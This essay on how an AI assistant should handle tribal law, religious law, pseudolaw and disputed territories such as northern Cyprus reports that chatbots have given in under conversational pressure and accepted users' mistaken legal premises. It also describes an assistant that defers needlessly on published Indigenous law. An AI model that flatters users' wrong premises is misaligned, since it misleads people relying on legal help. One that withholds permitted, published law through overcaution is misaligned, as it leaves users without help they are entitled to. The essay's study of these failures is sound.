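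An American judge recently argued that tribal courts rely on customs and values instead of well-defined law. Kieran Murphy replied in the Harvard Law Review that tribal law is "written, knowable, and publicly available", in a passage reprinted in Turtle Talk's *Muscogee (Creek) Nation SCT Strikes Down Special Justice Statute*. Murphy added that courts using traditional methods to settle disputes among members don't usually apply those methods to outsiders. This is a good answer for a business being sued by a tribal member, but a less complete one for two members who disagree about a custom.

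In a Yale Law Journal article, Fletcher discusses cases in which customs mattered. In one, the Navajo Supreme Court had to decide whether its courts could try Russell Means, an Oglala Sioux man who had married a Navajo woman. It held that they could. No one could have worked this out from the Navajo criminal code alone, because the court relied partly on Navajo custom, which treats a man in his position as an in-law with duties to his wife's people.

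Judges don't always know the customs. In *Affirming a Pragmatic Development*, Matha, then chief justice of the Ho-Chunk Nation's Supreme Court, disclaimed any "unique personal knowledge" of tribal tradition after nearly eighteen years on the bench. Courts can ask people who have that knowledge. Turtle Talk's *Lauren van Schilfgaarde on Tribal Lay Advocates* describes a tradition that doesn't depend wholly on lawyers, in which elders can serve as experts on customary law. In *Ellis*, tikanga experts prepared a statement that New Zealand's Supreme Court attached to its judgment. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that judges must give oral histories due weight as evidence, alongside written documents.

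These procedures supply information and also let the other side test it. When an elder testifies, the other side can ask who taught her the rule, whether another family tells it differently, and whether it covers the case at hand. A transcript in a model's training data may include the rule but none of those answers.

### What models get wrong

An assistant can go wrong by treating many peoples as one. Navajo children belong to their mother's clan, whereas Ho-Chunk clan membership traditionally passes through the father. An assistant that told a Ho-Chunk family that "Native American custom" favours the mother's relatives would name the wrong side of the family. Traditions also differ within a people. A Māori business owner told Hawke's Bay Today that each region and iwi (tribe) has its own truths, citing a South Island creation story with more deities than the version most people know.

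*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) tested this kind of flattening in literature. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet and Gemini 54 requests for material in three Indian traditions: a Rajasthani epic, Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. The models' texts resembled their own tradition more than the other two, but texts from different traditions were also rather alike, scoring 0.52 to 0.66 for similarity in meaning, where 1 means the same. The reference collections held only 42 passages, and similarity between literary texts doesn't show that a model would get a legal rule wrong. Still, a model that makes a Tamil poem resemble a Bengali tale could plausibly blend the inheritance customs of two neighbouring peoples.

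Models can also invent material. Arppe (2024), in *AI*, examined sample pages of a supposed Plains Cree dictionary and called books of this kind fraudulent gibberish. Cox's literature review, *AI in a Tribal Context* (2025), describes other AI-made language books with fictitious translations. By March 2026, CBC News was also reporting on AI-generated elders' teachings (*Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts*, 2026). Invented teachings are especially worrying for law because an elder's words may be the best evidence of a rule, and a fake could end up in a court filing or in the next model's training data.

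There is little evidence on how well AI handles tribal law itself. In *AI and Tribal Court Practice*, Fletcher (2025) studied AI-written research memoranda and court pleadings on tribal sovereign immunity, which generally protects tribes from being sued without their consent, and found great potential and some definite pitfalls. But immunity is a favourable subject for a model, since much of the law is in federal decisions that lawyers cite constantly. According to Fletcher, customary law can be much harder to find and apply, and even routine matters in tribal courts often raise questions that no earlier case has answered.

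A citation doesn't guarantee that the model got the rule right. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should count a claim as a hallucination if its source is real but doesn't support it. For instance, an assistant might cite a tribe's children's code and say that it favours grandmothers when it contains no such preference. A state court judge might not notice the error, and the tribe's lawyers might not be there to object.

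Users can introduce errors of their own. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that models may accept a layperson's mistaken legal premise and build an answer on it, though it presents this as likely and does not measure it. If the grandmother writes "under our law the child belongs with me", she may be reporting a custom she learned from her own grandmother or repeating something from a website. The assistant should ask where she heard it before drafting a statement to the court.

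### Who controls the knowledge

Some Indigenous law is available only to certain people. A rule about a ceremony or a burial place may belong to one clan, and others may have no right to hear it. Copyright law rarely protects such rules, because nobody wrote them down or the author died long ago. B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet* quotes Te Taka Keegan, a New Zealand computer scientist, who has warned that tools like ChatGPT learn from data they "should not necessarily have access to".

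The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 to address problems of this kind. As *IKTRACE* (2026) explains, the letters stand for four things:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should govern how others collect and use it.
- **Responsibility:** whoever works with the data should be accountable for how it supports the people it comes from.
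- **Ethics:** people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

Canadian First Nations use a related set of principles called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) treats OCAP and CARE as complementary, with CARE placing more emphasis on relationships and collective wellbeing.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, rejected corporate offers to buy its recordings of the Māori language and wrote its own licence to govern their use. Some Canadian First Nations now use AI systems whose contents they select and control. Such a system could withhold a clan's rule from outsiders, which a general assistant can't do reliably because it can seldom identify the user.

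CARE is a set of principles for people who collect and manage data. It doesn't bind a developer unless the developer adopts it or a contract or statute requires it, and it doesn't directly cover what an assistant should tell the grandmother. "Authority to control" could mean that a people may keep its law out of training data altogether. It could also mean that a tribe that publishes its children's code has used its authority to let everyone read and quote it.

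### Stating the law or deferring to its authorities

There is a good case for stating published Indigenous law as readily as any other. Tribes put their codes online because they expect people to follow them. An assistant that quotes Mississippi's adoption statute in full but tells the user to "consult an elder" about the Choctaw code implies that only the statute is real law. It may also leave her without help, since many tribal communities have few lawyers. Extra caution can also be a form of prejudice, and New Zealand's Supreme Court abandoned the colonial tests for tikanga partly because they required Māori custom to qualify on terms that suited English law.

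The case for deferring is strongest where the speaker's authority is part of the law. When a Navajo judge or a Māori expert states a custom, people who live by it can question or correct the statement, but they can't easily correct an assistant that gives thousands of strangers a confident version of it. Outsiders have written down Indigenous customs before, and officials have enforced the written version after the people themselves had changed the rule. A model could repeat that mistake faster and more often, and a small people with few published texts would struggle to counter it.

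Deferring to Indigenous authorities also has difficulties. The Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs and the elected councils gave different answers about the pipeline, so someone advised to ask the nation would not have known whom to ask. Some people have reason to avoid the local authorities, such as a woman who wants to challenge a custom that disinherits her. A court deadline may also pass before an elder or a tribal office replies.

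How an assistant should present a law depends more on the type of source than on whether the law is Indigenous. It can state a tribe's published code or a tribal court's decision directly, giving the tribe's name, the date and a warning if the text may be out of date. It can report a custom that a court has described, but should attribute it to that court and case, because the next judge may hear different evidence. If a custom has no such source, the assistant can explain what kind of rule may exist and who could confirm it, without filling the gap with a neighbouring people's law. If the only account comes from an anthropologist's old notes on restricted knowledge, the assistant has good reason not to reconstruct the details.

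So the assistant should fully explain ICWA and any children's code the grandmother's tribe has published. If she believes custom makes her the child's guardian, the assistant can help her write down who taught her the custom, which relatives would agree, and how the family has followed it before. She can then take those notes to the tribe's child-welfare office, where staff may know an elder who can testify.

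## Can people choose a law that belongs to no state?

Tribal law matters in the grandmother's case because of who the child is and where the child lives, not because anyone chose it. Other people want to choose the law that governs them. Two business partners may want Sharia to govern a loan between them, or siblings may want a rabbinical court to divide their parents' estate. A motorist may claim that he is bound only by the "common law" and not by the traffic code. With careful drafting, the partners and the siblings can get much of what they want, but the motorist's claim will probably just increase his fine.

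Lawyers use the term "party autonomy" for the freedom to choose which law governs a contract. A Brazilian exporter and a Korean buyer can choose English law for a sale that has nothing to do with England, and courts in many countries will respect the choice. But courts usually expect the parties to choose the law of a country, or of a place with its own legal system, such as Scotland or New York.

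### A loan "subject to" Sharia

The leading English case is *Beximco Pharmaceuticals Ltd & Ors v Shamil Bank of Bahrain EC* (2004). In 1995 and 1996 the bank advanced money to companies in Bangladesh's Beximco group through morabaha agreements, in which a financier buys goods that the customer wants and resells them to the customer at a higher price, payable later. The financier earns a profit on the sale instead of interest, which Islamic law forbids. English law was to govern the agreements, "subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a".

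The companies defaulted, and the bank won a judgment for about $49.7 million. The companies appealed, arguing that nobody had bought any goods and that the agreements were disguised loans at interest, which made them void under Sharia. Before the lawsuit, they had never objected to the arrangements on religious grounds.

The Court of Appeal decided for the bank. Lord Justice Potter held that the Rome Convention, the treaty that then governed choice of law in contracts, allowed parties to choose only the law of a country. The borrowers had conceded this and argued instead that the clause had added the relevant rules of Sharia to an English contract as terms. Potter accepted that parties can do this with, say, named articles of the French Civil Code, but said they must identify the rules, and "the principles of Sharia" did not identify any. He read the phrase as a description of how the bank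 did business.

A court that took the clause literally would also have had to choose between two experts. The bank's expert thought it was enough that the bank's own religious board had approved its dealings. The borrowers' expert, a retired Pakistani judge, said a court would have to look at what had really happened to the money. Potter doubted that commercial parties would want an English judge to settle such a question.

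His interpretation leaves the religious words with almost no legal effect, although both sides had signed them. It is easier to accept here because both sides knew the sales were a formality. A devout customer who had relied on the clause would have had a stronger complaint, but would still have lost under the reasoning about the law of a country.

English courts do apply Sharia when it is part of a country's law, as in the Hargeisa marriage case or when someone domiciled in Saudi Arabia dies. In *Al Midani v Al Midani* (1999), Mr Justice Rix called Sharia "a branch of foreign law" and thought it very likely that either Sharia or a version modified by Saudi law governed the agreement before him. The borrowers had difficulty because their clause did not point to any country's version.

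Three years later, in 2007, the Court of Appeal applied the same rule to Jewish law. The family of Rabbi Joseph Halpern and his wife Frieda had taken a dispute over the couple's estate to a rabbinical tribunal, then settled it by agreement. When some relatives sued to enforce the settlement, others argued that Jewish law governed it. ICLR's *Halpern v Halpern*, a law reporter's entry for the case, lists two questions: whether a non-national legal system can govern a contract, and whether Jewish law can help to interpret one. The court held that a non-national system cannot govern a contract, which left English or Swiss law. But it accepted that the settlement might have incorporated some principles of Jewish law as terms.

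People still mistakenly treat religious law as the law governing their agreements. In a judgment about compensation for land in London, recorded in UNILEX, a database of cases on international contracts, every party began the trial on the basis that Shia Sharia law governed all their agreements. The judge counted this among the case's "unusual complicating factors".

The European Union replaced the Rome Convention with a regulation in 2009. The European Commission had proposed letting parties choose some recognised non-state rules as the law governing their contract, but the final text only confirms that they may include such rules as contract terms. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU.

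### Other ways to use the same rules

Someone who asks an assistant for a contract "under Islamic law" may not need Islamic law to govern it. If the parties want an interest-free loan, the contract can choose English law and state that no interest is payable. An English judge would enforce that term without having to know why they wanted it. This works well for rules that fit into a few sentences but badly for a whole tradition of legal reasoning, because the judge will interpret the terms using English methods, even if experts explain how the tradition's own scholars understand them.

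Arbitration gives the parties more freedom. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whose award courts will normally enforce. Under the United Nations' model arbitration law, which many countries have adopted, arbitrators must apply the "rules of law" that the parties choose, which can include rules that belong to no state. England's Arbitration Act 1996 lets the parties choose a law or agree on "other considerations". In *Cohen v Boram* (1994), the court accepted an agreement under which English law governed the arbitration and a Beth Din, a rabbinical court, applied its own law and practice. The siblings could use the same arrangement for their parents' estate.

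State courts remain involved because only they can force a losing party to pay. In *Sterling v Rand & Anor* (2019), the losing side objected to enforcement, arguing in part that the award was unworkable, and the England and Wales High Court allowed expert evidence on Jewish law.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a decision made under religious law. In *Soleimany v Soleimany*, decided in the late 1990s, a father and son had smuggled carpets out of Iran and then disagreed over the profits. A Beth Din divided the money, since the smuggling made no difference under the Jewish law it applied. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the award on public policy grounds. Some places also restrict religious arbitration for particular kinds of dispute. Since 2006, an arbitrator's decision in an Ontario family dispute has had legal force only if the arbitrator applied the law of Ontario or another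 part of Canada.

The 2015 Hague Principles, a non-binding text from the international body that drafts conflict-of-laws treaties, would let parties choose non-state rules in court too. The rules must be generally accepted internationally or regionally as "neutral and balanced", and the forum's own law can exclude them. Codes of contract law written by international experts are the obvious candidates. Religious law would probably not qualify, since many of its followers would not call it neutral. The Principles cover only commercial contracts, so they would not have helped the Halperns. Paraguay passed a law based on them in 2015, but few countries have followed, so an assistant should check before presenting them as the law in force anywhere.

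### Law that follows membership

Some countries have what lawyers call personal law systems, in which the state applies religious law to family matters according to a person's community. Hindu and Muslim neighbours in Mumbai inherit under different rules. In Lebanon, each recognised religious community has its own law on marriage and divorce.

In countries such as India, religious law has the force of state law, so the problem in the Shamil Bank case does not arise. Which law applies depends on the community a person belongs to, and an assistant cannot work that out from the place alone. If a user in Mumbai asks who inherits her father's flat, the assistant needs to know which community's law applied to him, which may not match his beliefs. India's Hindu Succession Act covers anyone who is not Muslim, Christian, Parsi or Jewish, so it can apply to an atheist.

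Membership systems leave some room for choice. Indian couples can marry under a secular statute. Lebanon has no civil marriage ceremony, but it recognises civil marriages performed in Cyprus, and its civil courts may then apply Cypriot law to the couple's divorce. Lebanese couples can therefore avoid their personal law by marrying under a foreign state's law.

States sometimes refuse to let people opt out of a minority's religious law. A Muslim man in the Greek region of Thrace left everything to his wife in a will under Greece's ordinary civil code. His sisters argued that Sharia governed the estate because he had belonged to the Muslim minority. The Greek courts agreed, and the widow lost three-quarters of it. In *Molla Sali v Greece* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights ruled this discriminatory. In the court's view, a state may offer a minority its own law but may not force it on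 a member who has chosen the ordinary law.

### What a choice of law cannot do

A choice of law is an agreement, so it affects mainly the people who make it. Business partners may agree to settle their disputes under Jewish law, but their landlord, their employees and the tax office have not agreed to this. Even between the partners, the choice has limits. An agreement cannot remove criminal liability, and if two people in Germany choose Swiss law for a contract with no link to Switzerland, the German rules that parties may never waive still apply.

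In the 1970s Leonard Casley, a wheat farmer in Western Australia, tried to leave Australian law by declaring his farm an independent principality, with himself as Prince Leonard. *Pseudolaw and sovereign citizens* (Hobbs, 2026), a research paper for the parliament of New South Wales, traces his claim to a misreading of Magna Carta and the 1941 Atlantic Charter, a wartime statement by Britain and the United States. Other Australians then founded small "nations" of their own. The Casley family eventually had to sell the farm to pay its Australian tax bill.

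### Sealand, network states and special zones

Casley's principality was a micronation, a self-declared state that no government recognizes. In 1978, the Administrative Court of Cologne considered another one, Sealand, a wartime gun platform off eastern England that a former British officer occupied in 1967 and declared independent. A German who had acquired Sealand's "citizenship" asked the court to declare that he had therefore lost his German nationality.

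The court held that he was still German because Sealand was not a state. It had no territory in the legal sense, since a platform on pillars is not a natural part of the earth's surface. Its citizens also did not count as a people. The judges said that a people could be small but had to share a lasting communal life, and Sealand's hundred or so citizens had come together mainly for business and tax reasons.

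The territory argument need not threaten Tuvalu's statehood, even if Tuvalu one day depends on artificial structures. The Cologne court was deciding whether a new state had come into existence, but Tuvalu is already a state, so the presumption of continuity would apply to it. Its people also have the shared life that the court could not find on the platform.

The investor Balaji Srinivasan popularised a newer version of the idea in his 2022 book, *The Network State*. An online community would organise, buy land in several countries and eventually win diplomatic recognition. On the Cologne court's reasoning, a common interest and a membership list would not make its members a people. Buying land doesn't give the community sovereignty either, because the buyer only owns the land under the host country's law. Like any club, the community can still bind its members by contract and arrange arbitration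 between them.

Special zones are different because a state creates them. The Dubai International Financial Centre has its own courts and its own commercial law, written in English. Its rules are binding because the United Arab Emirates amended its constitution to allow such zones. The country's criminal law still applies inside them.

A state can also try to take a zone's powers back. Honduras authorised semi-autonomous zones in 2013, and a company founded Próspera, one such zone, on the island of Roatán. The Honduran congress repealed the legislation in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional in 2024. The company maintains that legal guarantees and investment treaties protect its position. Someone who has registered a business in Próspera therefore has a real legal question about what the state promised and whether it could withdraw that promise, unlike Sealand's "citizens",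 who have no comparable promise to rely on.

### When the choice is only a form of words

In 2012 Dennis Meads, who was getting divorced in Alberta, told the court that he was separate from a legal entity that bore his name. According to this "strawman" argument, debts and court orders bind only the entity. In *Meads v Meads*, Associate Chief Justice Rooke used the case to review many related claims. Bennett Jones' *Alberta Court Skewers Gibberish Legal Arguments* (2012) explains that he called the people who make them "Organized Pseudolegal Commercial Argument litigants". Promoters sell scripts for these arguments.

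Rooke also rejected the tactic of posting someone a document and treating silence as acceptance. Much of pseudolaw misuses party autonomy in this way, with believers treating the state's authority as a contract offer they can decline. According to Hobbs, they regard birth certificates and driving licences as hidden contracts. On that basis, a man convicted of speeding argued unsuccessfully that he was merely "occupying or inhabiting" land known as Queensland and had no agreement with its police.

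The sources are often genuine. One Australian borrower cited Magna Carta to avoid paying a mortgage. Magna Carta doesn't cancel mortgages, but checking that the citation is real would not expose the mistake. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* suggests checking whether an authority supports a claim for the relevant place, date, court and stage of the case.

Such arguments can lead to larger fines or prison. Medianet (2025) describes an Australian parking fine that grew to $5,085 after a conviction, a levy and the council's legal costs. Two other Australians went to prison for 30 days for contempt of court. But a filing that makes these arguments may also contain a valid claim. In 2022 a New Zealand judge found a possible breach of contract in papers full of sovereign-citizen theory, filed by someone who could not afford a lawyer.

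In Germany, Peter Fitzek had himself crowned king of a "Kingdom of Germany" in 2012, and his followers ran unlicensed banking and insurance businesses. The federal interior ministry banned the group in May 2025, when it claimed about 6,000 members, and police arrested Fitzek. The ministry used the ordinary law on associations, which allows a ban if a group's activities break criminal law or attack the constitutional order, so it did not need to debate whether the kingdom was a state.

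Some groups claim to be exempt from state law by invoking Indigenous status or old treaties. In *Meads*, Rooke described "Moorish" litigants who claim that the courts have no authority over them, some on the grounds that they are North America's original inhabitants. American groups of this kind cite an eighteenth-century treaty between the United States and Morocco. Another group, the Little Shell Pembina Band of North America, attracted people with no Native ancestry who wanted immunity from taxes and traffic law. Its name closely resembles that of the Little Shell Tribe of Chippewa Indians in Montana, a genuine tribe that the federal government did not recognise until December 2019.

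Young and Lobbert (2026), in *Prefiguring Subjection*, object to treating pseudolaw as mere delusion. They see its believers as acting out a legal order "as if" the sovereignty they want already existed. This helps explain why believers keep using its arguments after losing in court. It does not make those arguments valid, and a user about to stop paying a mortgage needs to know that first.

### Chatbots and pseudolegal filings

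Pseudolaw and AI-generated text can both mislead people by creating an illusion of meaning, according to the legal scholar Joe McIntyre, whose abstract appears in barnoldlaw's *Pseudolaw and GenAI* (2025). A chatbot can produce convincing legal language in seconds. University of South Australia (2025) reported hundreds of pseudolaw cases in New South Wales within six months. It also reported McIntyre's warning that the movement's rise overlaps with growing use of generative AI. That overlap does not show that one caused the other.

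Attorneys in American mortgage disputes also told Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, that they were finding invented citations and debunked arguments throughout lawsuits that people without lawyers had written with AI. One of them, quoted in Bradley's *Jonathan Kolodziej Quoted in National Mortgage News on Rise of AI-Generated Lawsuits* (2026), said that courts could once easily dismiss a "chicken scratch" claim, but that a plausible document citing precedents takes more work. He thought the results of cases had hardly changed. He defends mortgage companies, so his view of the borrowers' claims is not neutral.

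Doughty Street Chambers' *Lessons from Australia and the United States* describes how, in December 2025, an Australian court raised the possibility that a chatbot had influenced a woman challenging a $123 speeding fine. She demanded that each judge guarantee her human rights and mentioned a "constitutional expert". The judges called the expert's arguments "legal nonsense". They did not find out whether the expert was a model such as ChatGPT, but said that if it was, she should ask a lawyer for a second opinion.

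AI can also add to a court's work in cases that don't involve pseudolaw. According to TechSpot, a Minnesota court dismissed a man's handwritten complaint in less than a month. With help from ChatGPT and Claude, he returned with a typed complaint and 50 further filings. Court staff had to process all of them before the judge dismissed the case again.

It is harder to say whether current models go along with pseudolaw when asked. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that some of the five chatbots tested "caved really badly" under conversational pressure, but the test was about factual consistency, not law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) is more relevant. It alters legal texts to make a wrong answer look right without stating it, for example by shifting an effective date or the boundary of a jurisdiction. But the altered text must still be valid as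 legal context, and a pseudolegal script is not.

A direct test could present the strawman argument as a question, as a drafting request and as something the user takes for granted. It should also include real legal disputes, such as whether a Navajo court can hear a case. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by dismissing every unfamiliar claim to authority.

### Telling a contested legal order from a fiction

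An assistant faces the same difficulty in conversation. It can consider whether any court, registry or border post acts on the claimed law, whether a community lives by it, and whether it is meant to bind only people who consent. The table applies these questions to five examples.

| Claimed authority | Do outside officials act on it? | Does a community live by it? | Only over consenting members? |
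|---|---|---|---|
| Somaliland | Sometimes, as in the English marriage case | Yes | No |
| A Beth Din deciding a contract dispute | Yes, courts can enforce its award | Yes | Yes |
| Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs | Rarely; a judge granted an injunction against their supporters | Yes | No |
| Sealand | No | Hardly | Mostly |
| "Kingdom of Germany" | No | Some followers did | It claimed so |

The first question is often the one the user most needs answered, because a document that no official accepts will not get anyone across a border. But it is a poor test of whether a legal order is real, because it favours groups that governments already accept. Before December 2019, a check of federal recognition would have given the same result for the real Little Shell Tribe and for the group with the similar name. A government can also make the answer no by banning what a legal order requires. From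 1885 to 1951, Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremony at which peoples of the Pacific coast transferred names, rights and property before witnesses. Officials punished people for following that law, but this does not show that the law did not exist.

Sealand's supporters cite a 1968 English case as evidence that it is a state. The court declined to try Sealand's founder over shots fired from the platform, but it decided only that the platform lay outside British territorial waters.

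Asking whether a community lives by its law gives better results for suppressed peoples than asking whether that law is recognized, because marriages, inheritances and settled quarrels then count as evidence. It also helps to ask whether the law ever goes against the person who relies on it. People regularly lose cases in a working legal order and accept the result, whereas Hobbs finds that pseudolaw invariably frees its believers from their obligations. But a people whose children the state took away may have only a few elders who remember the rules, while the Kingdom of Germany had followers who used its bank. An outsider who visited both might see more signs of a working law in the kingdom.

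Consent separates a Beth Din from a state, but it is a poor test of whether a law is genuine. Every government claims authority over people who never agreed to it, as do many Indigenous nations on their own land. A promoter with paying subscribers would pass the test, and a religious tribunal whose members appear under family pressure might too. How a body treats outsiders is a better guide. One Australian pseudolaw group commissioned fake sheriffs who harassed parents and children in custody disputes. A tribal court's custody ruling can also affect people who object, but federal law defines the court's jurisdiction and the parties can challenge it.

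All three questions work better when asked about a particular claim than about the person making it. Hobbs notes that Indigenous Australians have used sovereign-citizen arguments in native title cases, where courts decide whether a people still holds rights to its land under its own law. A claimant may have a real connection to the land but be relying on a worthless script from the internet. An assistant can tell her that the strawman argument will fail, then help her gather evidence of her family's connection to the land.

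## How should an assistant state the law when authorities disagree?

The Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus has courts, police and a land registry, and people there live by its rules. A foreigner can buy a house there and receive a title deed. But the Republic of Cyprus claims the same land, and its courts have imprisoned people for deals that the northern registry accepts. If the foreigner asks an assistant whether they may buy, an unqualified "yes" could lead to their arrest, while "no" would misdescribe the law in force where the house stands.

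### Five possible rules

An assistant could adopt a general rule in advance about whose law to state when authorities disagree. Courts have long relied on recognition and effective control, so the arguments about them come largely from case law. Applying them to an assistant is extrapolation, as are the other three rules below.

The assistant could follow the recognition policy of the developer's home government. This would extend the "one voice" principle from courts to companies. The main advantage is that an accountable government has made and published the decision, so the company doesn't need its own foreign policy. But a government's recognition policy sometimes doesn't settle which law applies, even for that government. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a state, yet its Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 treats the law that people in Taiwan actually apply as the applicable law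 there. An assistant that looked only at recognition might refer a tenant in Taipei to Beijing's statutes, which no court in Taipei would use.

Following United Nations practice would at least give every developer the same standard. It is most useful when governments have jointly condemned a seizure of territory. *Legal consequences (criminal and/or civil) for foreign citizens*, a warning to buyers from Cyprus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cites two Security Council resolutions from 1983 and 1984 that call on all states not to recognise any state in Cyprus other than the Republic of Cyprus. But such resolutions rarely deal with everyday law, and vetoes can keep them unchanged for decades. The main resolution on Kosovo dates from 1999, when the UN took over the territory's administration. Someone buying a flat in Pristina today needs to know the land law that Kosovo's parliament has passed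 since then.

Under a rule of effective control, the assistant would state the law of whoever governs the place where the user is. Lord Denning was willing to apply such law to people's everyday affairs, and the local police and registry will act on it. The rule fails when the user and the problem are in different places. Someone in Leeds who asked about buying a house in Kyrenia, on Cyprus's northern coast, would get English law. Using the law of whoever controls the house's location would fix that, but the buyer would then hear only the northern rules and might not learn of the Republic's law until they reached a checkpoint.

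The assistant could also apply whichever law the user names. People who ask about northern law on foreign buyers may have good reasons and deserve an answer. But people often name one law because they don't know that another can also apply to them. The rule therefore works worst for the users who most need help, and it gives no answer when the user names no law.

Finally, the assistant could report which authority will enforce what, and where. It could then tell users what is likely to happen to them without deciding who the rightful sovereign is. In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly advised law students to look at law as a "bad man" would, caring only about what the courts will do to him. But this approach can leave out law that nobody enforces. In 1890, a report on the potlatch would have described Canada's ban and omitted the law that the ceremony upheld. The approach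 also requires more facts than the other rules, and any of those facts may be out of date.

Reporting which law is enforced is still the best default, but the assistant should start with the law the user asked about and include an unenforced law if people live by it and it bears on the request. It should treat recognition and UN positions as facts that affect what officials will do. For example, a French court will act on the Republic's arrest warrant because the Republic is the recognised state.

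### Stating a law without endorsing it

An assistant that reports several authorities' laws will often write "you must" or "you may" under rules made by governments whose right to rule is disputed. It can do this without endorsing their right to rule by making what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called detached statements, which speak from a point of view the speaker need not share. For example, a meat-eater might tell a vegetarian friend, "You shouldn't eat that, it has ham in it." This is real advice, and "shouldn't" is correct, even though the speaker sees nothing wrong with eating ham. A lawyer also makes a detached statement when she tells a client about a duty under a statute she considers wicked.

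*Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) explains that a detached statement is informative and normative but does not convey that the speaker accepts the point of view behind it. A committed statement conveys that acceptance. For example, "Under the rules in northern Cyprus, a foreigner needs a permit to buy a house" is detached, while "The northern authorities are entitled to make you get a permit" is committed.

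Philosophers disagree about how detached statements work, and at least one has argued that the notion is unworkable. McBride analyses them as "wide-scope" statements, in which the "ought" covers a whole conditional. On this analysis, the statement to the dinner guest means roughly "you ought to make sure that, if you accept vegetarianism, you leave the ham." An assistant doesn't need to settle this debate, since lawyers talk this way every day, but it should keep the condition visible. If it writes "under northern law" once and then "you need a permit" three paragraphs later, a reader may think the second sentence states everything the law requires.

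Some would object that a statement with this label still misleads. "Under the law of the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, foreigners may buy two houses" is accurate but leaves out the dispute. A reader who knows little about the island could conclude that buying in Kyrenia is as safe as buying in Lisbon, and lose a great deal of money.

An assistant should mention the dispute whenever another authority might treat the user's act differently and can reach the user or their property. It should therefore tell the house buyer about the Republic. It doesn't need to do so for someone who asks how to pay a parking fine in Kyrenia, because no other authority will collect or cancel the fine. A paragraph on the island's status would only make the office's address harder to find.

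This reply won't satisfy people who object to the name. The Cypriot ministry calls the northern government "the illegal secessionist entity", and the British government's guidance, *Cyprus*, puts the Turkish Cypriot "authorities" in quotation marks. On the other side, T-VINE's *Summons against Turkish Cypriot diplomat raises alarm for exchange-title property owners* calls the Republic's territory "South Cyprus". "The authorities in northern Cyprus" is a reasonable compromise because it identifies the offices without saying whether they belong to a legitimate state.

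Hatzimihail draws a related distinction between cases that involve the law of a contested place and cases in which the court is called on to acknowledge the political entity itself, openly or by implication. He recommends "principled pragmatism", which takes account of both private interests and political effects. An assistant's wording has little political effect in any one conversation, but it may reach millions of people, so the assistant has more reason than a single judge to choose neutral terms.

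### Buying a house in northern Cyprus: the local rules

After the Turkish invasion of 1974, Greek Cypriots fled or were expelled from the north, and Turkish Cypriots left homes behind in the south. The northern authorities took ownership of property the Greek Cypriots had left and gave much of it to other people. *Displacement in Cyprus* (Gürel, 2012) describes the resulting property system as highly incompatible with the south's in some respects.

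A buyer may come across several kinds of title. Some land had Turkish Cypriot owners before 1974. Other land has an "exchange" title, which the northern authorities gave to Turkish Cypriots in return for property they had lost in the south, or a "gift" title, which the authorities gave on other grounds. The northern registry treats all of these as valid, but exchange and gift land often belonged to Greek Cypriots.

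Foreigners also need permission to buy. According to *Northern Cyprus Property Laws for Foreigners*, from the property portal Realting, the interior ministry and then the Council of Ministers must approve the purchase, which usually takes three to six months. The buyer must register the contract within 30 days of signing. Cyprus Mail's *North grants rights to buy property to over 2000 foreign nationals* (2025) reports that the north changed its limits that year so that most foreigners could buy two houses or three apartments, and Turkish nationals three houses or six apartments. In 2024, 6,951 foreigners received permission. The British guidance warns that officials can refuse permission without giving a reason, even for land with a Turkish Cypriot title from before 1974.

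### The Republic's criminal law

The Republic of Cyprus applies its law to the whole island, including the part it doesn't control. Under article 303A of its Criminal Code, a person who deals in someone else's land with intent to defraud can go to prison for up to seven years, or five for an attempt. The ministry's warning lists selling, renting out and advertising such land, as well as accepting a sale, so the article can apply to buyers too. Since 2006 the Republic has also claimed the power to prosecute people for acts committed abroad if the land is in Cyprus.

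According to the British guidance, the owners for this purpose are the people on the Republic's land register, including Greek Cypriots displaced in 1974. The 2006 amendment does not apply to deals made before 20 October 2006.

The first people sent to prison under this law were two Hungarians, convicted in May 2025. Permanent Mission of Cyprus to the UN (2025) reported the court's view that the Republic keeps its sovereign rights over all its territory, though the occupation prevents it from exercising effective control in the north. In October 2025 the property developer Simon Aykut received five years in prison. He had faced 242 charges and admitted 40 in a deal with the prosecution, according to Cyprus Mail's *Aykut jailed for five years* (2025). Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian national gets two-and-a-half-year sentence for property usurpation* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian man was sentenced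 in June 2026 to two and a half years for offences centred on advertising and promotion.

On 3 December 2026 a Hungarian estate agent was sentenced to three and a half years in prison after admitting 22 charges. That term was for buying and selling flats, and he received a concurrent two and a half years for advertising (Cyprus News Agency, *Φυλάκιση 3,5 ετών σε Ούγγρο για σφετερισμό ελληνοκυπριακών περιουσιών στα κατεχόμενα*, 2026). He had sold seven flats worth about €800,000 (Politis, *Στη φυλακή για 3,5 χρόνια ο Ούγγρος κτηματομεσίτης για σφετερισμό ελληνοκυπριακών περιουσιών*, 2026). The day after the sentencing, police arrested a 59-year-old man over the alleged advertising of construction projects in the north (Cyprus Mail, *59-year-old man arrested for usurping Greek Cypriot property*, 2026).

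All of these people had worked in property or advertised it, so their cases are weak evidence of what would happen to someone who bought one house to live in. Such a buyer could argue that they trusted the northern title and never intended to defraud anyone. That argument would be harder to make if they had read the ministry's warning. An assistant should tell the buyer that prosecution is possible, without implying that it is likely.

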